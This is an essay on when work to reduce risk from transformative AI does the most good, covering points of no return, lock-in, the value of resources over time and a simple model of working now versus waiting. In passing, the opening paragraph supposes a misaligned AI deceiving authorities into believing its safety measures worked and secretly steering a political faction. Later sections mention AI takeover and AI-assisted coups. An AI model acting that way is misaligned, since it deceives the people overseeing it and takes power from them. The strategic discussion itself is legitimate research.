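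People who wait for the economy to speed up could miss the point at which they lose influence. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo (2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*) objects that faster growth and the loss of influence are separate effects of better AI, which may depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories and displace established competitors. Before then, a single AI that costs a million dollars a day could direct a political faction from behind the scenes. People could also lose influence without an AI seizing power, if one with bad goals persuaded the authorities that the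 measures meant to make it safe had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. The world economy began to grow much faster only around 1850, but by 1700 European powers already dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas and the East Indies. He thinks it was unclear in the year 1000 which culture would dominate the world, and that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and other analogies fit the opposite view.

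The best objection to Kokotajlo's claim about growth came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whose reply Kokotajlo reported a year later. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so that each generation of AI speeds up the economy before a substantially better one arrives. Matthew Barnett, now of Mechanize, took Kokotajlo's side in a comment. He pointed out that the steam engine and the electric dynamo forced businesses into costly reorganisation, and that growth can even slow down at first. Software spreads faster than dynamos did, so these examples are not conclusive. Another objection is that there are many more ways to make money than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and that automating only some of those tasks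 could be enough to cause a point of no return.

He doesn't claim to know which will come first, and his modest conclusion seems right. Growth figures are weak evidence of whether people still have time, though normal growth suggests they do and a boom would suggest they don't.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about the date made a more basic objection, that a point of no return exists only relative to what people can do. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is falling and only a net can stop it. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum each second, so a net that can hold 20 units can stop it during about the first two seconds of its fall, and a net that can hold 49 can stop it during the first five. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on the strength of the net. Similarly, a researcher whose only tool is a better training method may lose her chance when a company finishes training its model,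 while a government that can shut down data centres may keep its chance for longer.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had meant the ability of a particular group, measured against the influence it has today. If the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return is still the time when most of what remains disappears. The commenter thought that influence would be lost over so many events that no single date would be useful. That may well be true, but a planner doesn't need an exact date. If transformative AI arrives in 2032 and most of her influence disappears during 2030, a five-year plan started at the end of 2026 will finish about a year too late.

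A point of no return gives people a reason to finish early, but it doesn't show that their influence peaks early. Their influence could rise every year until shortly before that point and then collapse. How long before that point it peaks depends on how quickly people learn what to do.

### Better knowledge and cheaper labour near the transition

People usually understand a danger better when it is close. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of understanding dangers that are further away. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more than research. If she had waited, she would have known better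 what to work on.

MacAskill points out that people learned only in the 2010s how successful deep learning would be, and therefore what technical AI safety work would probably involve. A researcher who designed safeguards in 1995 for the AI of that time could have contributed little. Someone working in the last year before the transition can test the systems that will bring it about, or at least their immediate predecessors.

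AI labour also gets cheaper. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the price of AI of a given quality fell about 500-fold between late 2022 and early 2025, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, a donor who would have to spend $1 million today to have AI check computer code for security flaws could buy the same work for about $100,000 a year from now. For work of this kind, waiting a year is then better unless the work has more than a 90% chance of coming too late. Forethought also estimates that once AI research effort matches the human total, it would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5% a year.

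In *It's Crunch Time*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cotra discusses a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development and people use AI to help align its more capable successors. One person directing thousands of AI researchers could then achieve more than in their whole previous career. But the trend in AI prices probably exaggerates what an outsider could buy, because the most useful labour would come from the newest models, which are expensive and which companies may keep for themselves. Everybody else would also want that labour in the same months.

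Bostrom's (2026) working paper offers another reason to think that the last stretch matters most. He judges the timing of superintelligence by how it affects particular people rather than by the size of the future. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which would let developers study a system they actually had. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The pause would also come when competition is fiercest.

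The main objection to a peak during the transition is that people would still make many of the decisions and would have very little time to make them. Forethought asks readers to imagine the technological and political changes of the past century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but officials often choose advisers for their loyalty and might ignore even excellent AI advice if they disliked it.

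A unit of work could do far more during the transition if it is spent on research, and far less if it is spent trying to change a minister's mind, so a single date for the peak of influence would not reflect this difference.

### Which tasks can wait for AI help

Some people conclude that the only thing to do now is align AI, since an aligned superintelligence could solve every other problem and a misaligned one would make the others irrelevant. Forethought partly agrees, since if AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra work now on finding drugs by hand helps only until then. But some problems will arrive before AI can help with them, and some chances to act will be gone by then.

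A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government, and then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have undone the coup. People who want to seize power already have money, offices and followers, so Forethought expects this danger to arrive before the danger of a takeover by AI alone. AI that manipulates public opinion may also come before AI that can competently help govern.

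Other opportunities depend on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after a race to superintelligence, and can instead agree to a guaranteed 20% share. If it values a share of the world by its square root, so that each extra bit is worth less than the last, the gamble is worth 0.2 and the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, so it should sign. Once it has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and the agreed share is still worth only about 0.45, so it would no longer sign. Any agreement therefore needs a way to hold the winner to it. A country that values each extra bit equally would have no reason to prefer the guarantee even before the race.

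Precedents and delays are also reasons to work early. Forethought expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last important one had stayed nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. People also need time to learn, and most of those in office when superintelligence arrives will have won their positions before anybody knew it was coming.

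| Kind of task | Examples | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do it much better, in time | Finding drugs by hand, detailed rules for nanotechnology | Mostly later |
| The danger arrives before good AI help | Preventing an AI-assisted coup, limiting manipulation | Now |
| The opportunity closes early | Agreements to share power, norms for autonomous weapons | Now |
| People and institutions are slow | Negotiating treaties, training officials | Start now |
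| It brings AI help forward | Collecting data, letting officials use good models | Now |

The last row could matter more than its examples suggest. If AI would otherwise become able to help with a danger three months after it appears, work that brings that help forward by four months could make it available before the danger appears. Forethought reported in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive fields could not easily use the strongest models available to the public.

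Many tasks also have a part that can wait and a part that can't. People can put off deciding how to divide up other star systems until AI can help them think about it. But they might first have to agree to send no probes beyond the solar system in the meantime, because settlers could arrive before the decision is made, and Forethought thinks that whoever holds a star system could probably defend it.

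Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will redo a piece of research in time, and so well that today's version adds nothing. The expected value of doing the research now is then about 30% of what it would otherwise be, which may still be more than that of a less important project that AI will never touch. METR found that models do worse on judgement than on checkable tasks, which is a reason to put the probability lower for questions of strategy and ethics than for engineering. A little work on a question that can probably wait is therefore worthwhile, because somebody will have a rough answer if AI doesn't help in time.

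### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill argues that influence has risen throughout history, mainly because knowledge has grown, and that both will keep rising. He would rather an educated European in 1600 had passed resources on to the present than spent them. That person would not have known about most risks to human survival, and could not have stopped an asteroid even if they had known. They might have believed that witches summoned storms and that mice came from straw. They probably thought slavery was natural, so their priorities would have been very different from ours.

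The comparison with 1970 is closer, since people then already knew that nuclear weapons, and perhaps AI, could be dangerous. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Philosophers began to study population ethics seriously after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984, and MacAskill doubts that anyone would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes without that work. He thinks the same pattern holds for helping people alive at the time. In the 1920s, cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people did not exist. By the 1970s, donors could help to eradicate smallpox, but they had no reliable way to tell in advance that this effort would succeed so well when many other aid projects failed.

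MacAskill expects later people to settle questions that still confuse us, such as how well civilisation would recover from a disaster, or how to compare a tiny chance of an enormous benefit with a likely but small one. Even if later people are always wiser, he argues, waiting to spend will at some point do more harm than good, because learning will eventually slow down while each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

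The induction has a weakness where AI is concerned, because every period in MacAskill's sample came before any permanent lock-in, so we can't use the rising trend to estimate how likely lock-in is. If it happens, knowledge can keep growing while influence falls to nearly nothing. Historians in 2400 might understand what people should have done in 2030 but be unable to do it themselves. Part of the past rise in influence also came from new dangers. MacAskill counts our ability to work on risks from AI and synthetic biology, which people a few decades ago could hardly do, as an improvement in our opportunities. If people get through these dangers, their descendants will know more but may have fewer dangers to prevent.

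Forethought describes several ways in which lock-in could happen. A regime could copy an AI's values exactly and keep them forever, whereas human supporters change their minds. Automated armies could enforce a treaty even after both sides had come to regret it, and a world government might face no rival able to displace it. None of this is certain, and several of these technologies don't exist yet. Suppose later people would have five times our influence if nothing were locked in, and none if everything were. Their expected influence would exceed ours if the probability of lock-in were below 80%. If they would have only twice our influence without lock-in, that threshold would fall to 50%.

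MacAskill accepts that people living before a lock-in can matter a great deal, because they may prevent extinction or shape the values of those alive when the lock-in happens. So even if influence peaks in 2035, people in 2027 still have some, perhaps largely through their effect on those who will be in charge in 2035.

Without lock-in, the transition might bring MacAskill's later peak much closer. If AI packs a century of research into ten years, people could have the knowledge he expects of the 22nd century by about 2040, within the lifetimes of many of today's donors. But he also notes that today's civilisation is small, so any given sum is a larger share of its resources. If the economy grows fiftyfold and a donor's savings do not, she will live in a wiser world but have less power to affect it. Some decisions will probably be settled by then and others still open, so she would do best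 to spend now on those the transition may settle and save for the rest, such as how to use new medical knowledge.

### What keeps its value until the peak

If the peak is a few years off, people should put more effort into things they can use when it arrives. Ord gives four reasons to do some kinds of work early, even though it is hard to foresee what will be useful. Changing direction helps more the sooner one does it. The earlier people improve their skills or the way an organisation works, the longer they benefit. Some work makes more work possible later, as when one person recruits others. And some research has to happen in stages, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

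In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much early as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much early. He said that an early hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours later. At 20% growth a year, that takes about 25 years. Ord's readers seemed to have about that long, since a survey of experts at the time gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of human-level AI. In five years, the same hour produces only about two and a half. The case for recruiting first was strong in 2014, but it is much weaker for someone who expects the peak around 2030.

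Ord recommends building up general resources, such as money and political influence, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. But some of these resources hold their value longer than others.

| Resource | Over five years | At the peak | How people lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grows by 28% at 5% a year | Buys AI labour and anything else for sale | Investments crash, or there is nothing useful left to buy |
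| Trained people | General skills keep, knowledge of particular models goes out of date | Can start at once | They leave the field, or AI does their work |
| Institutions | Keep well once they work | Can use powers they already have | They collapse, or their rules fit the wrong problem |
| Political trust | Fades as officials change jobs | Gets a hearing when there are days to decide | Elections, or a warning that proves false |

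Money is the easiest resource to store but, as Taylor and MacAskill argued, it is hard to use quickly unless outsiders can buy cheap AI labour with it. Forethought's note on timelines adds that shares in today's leading AI companies are a good investment mainly if the transition comes soon. If it takes longer, an AI slump or new competitors could destroy much of their value.

Trained people stay most useful if they can change subject. Recruiting school pupils does little for a transition in 2027 and much more for one in 2035. Training people in methods for today's models is less useful if the transition comes late, because the models will have changed.

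Building institutions and political trust takes time more than money. A regulator that already has the power to inspect AI companies can use it during a crisis, but nobody can set one up in two weeks. Trust is even harder to build quickly, and a minister with twenty minutes to decide will listen to somebody she already knows. Supporting junior politicians who might later hold higher office takes many years before it gives any influence, but an official's own adviser may earn her trust in two or three. Trust fades when people change jobs, so advisers have to keep renewing it until they need it.

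These differences suggest that funders should save some of their money and spend the rest now on people, institutions and relationships. Models of how fast to spend give different rates. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. In the model of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stays at or below 5% even if AI arrives soon, though its author says the model is certainly wrong in its details. The choice of model therefore affects how much money would be left for a peak in 2031. Leaving aside investment returns, a fund that spends 5% of its capital each year still has 77% after five years, and one that spends 35% has about 12%.

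### A unit of work now against one in five years

Suppose a funder can pay for a year of a researcher's work now or for the same year's work in five years. Work now does one unit of good. In five years the researcher will understand the systems better and have AI assistants, so she will do *m* units if people can still affect the outcome, and nothing if the window has closed. If the chance that it closes first is *q*, the later year is worth

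(1 − *q*) × *m*.

If the window closes when the milestones forecast by Ord and Greenblatt arrive, *q* would be about 20% on Ord's figures and 50% on Greenblatt's. Kokotajlo's point of no return might come before either milestone, so the last column uses 80%.

| Good done by a later year of work if the window is open | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
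| 3 units | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 units | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Waiting is better wherever the figure is above 1. Ord's and Greenblatt's estimates of *q* lead to different choices only if *m* is between 1.25 and 2. Both favour waiting if *m* is higher than that and acting now if it is lower. The bottom row uses the factor of ten that Ord gave for narrow research, but he had decades in mind, and five years would rarely improve anyone's aim that much. *m* also depends on the work. It might be 3 for testing how models deceive people, and well below 1 for starting a treaty negotiation that takes six years. If the funder earns 5% a year on the money while she waits, and researchers' pay stays the same, she can multiply each figure by 1.28.

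The chance of closing is spread over the five years, so she can reconsider each year. If the annual chance is constant, a 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year. If *m* rises steadily to 3, the value of a year's work grows by about 25% a year, so waiting another year multiplies its expected value by 1.25 × 0.87, or about 1.09. She should keep waiting while this multiplier is above 1, and spend once a year's delay improves the work by less than about 15%.

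Some research may be worth doing now even when the figures favour waiting. Ord notes that early research can show whether a risk is real, attract academics who would otherwise ignore it, and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. Because returns diminish, the first few researchers on a neglected problem may also achieve more now than the thousandth will in five years.

The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, although some work can change it. Suppose people are saving 1,000 researcher-years for later, each of which will do 3 units of good if the window is still open. Someone who now helps pass a law that delays the most dangerous systems, and so lowers the chance of the window closing from 50% to 49.9%, adds 0.001 × 1,000 × 3 = 3 units of expected good. That is twice the 1.5 units she would add by saving one more researcher-year. The more other people save for a later peak,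 the more good she can do by making that peak more likely.
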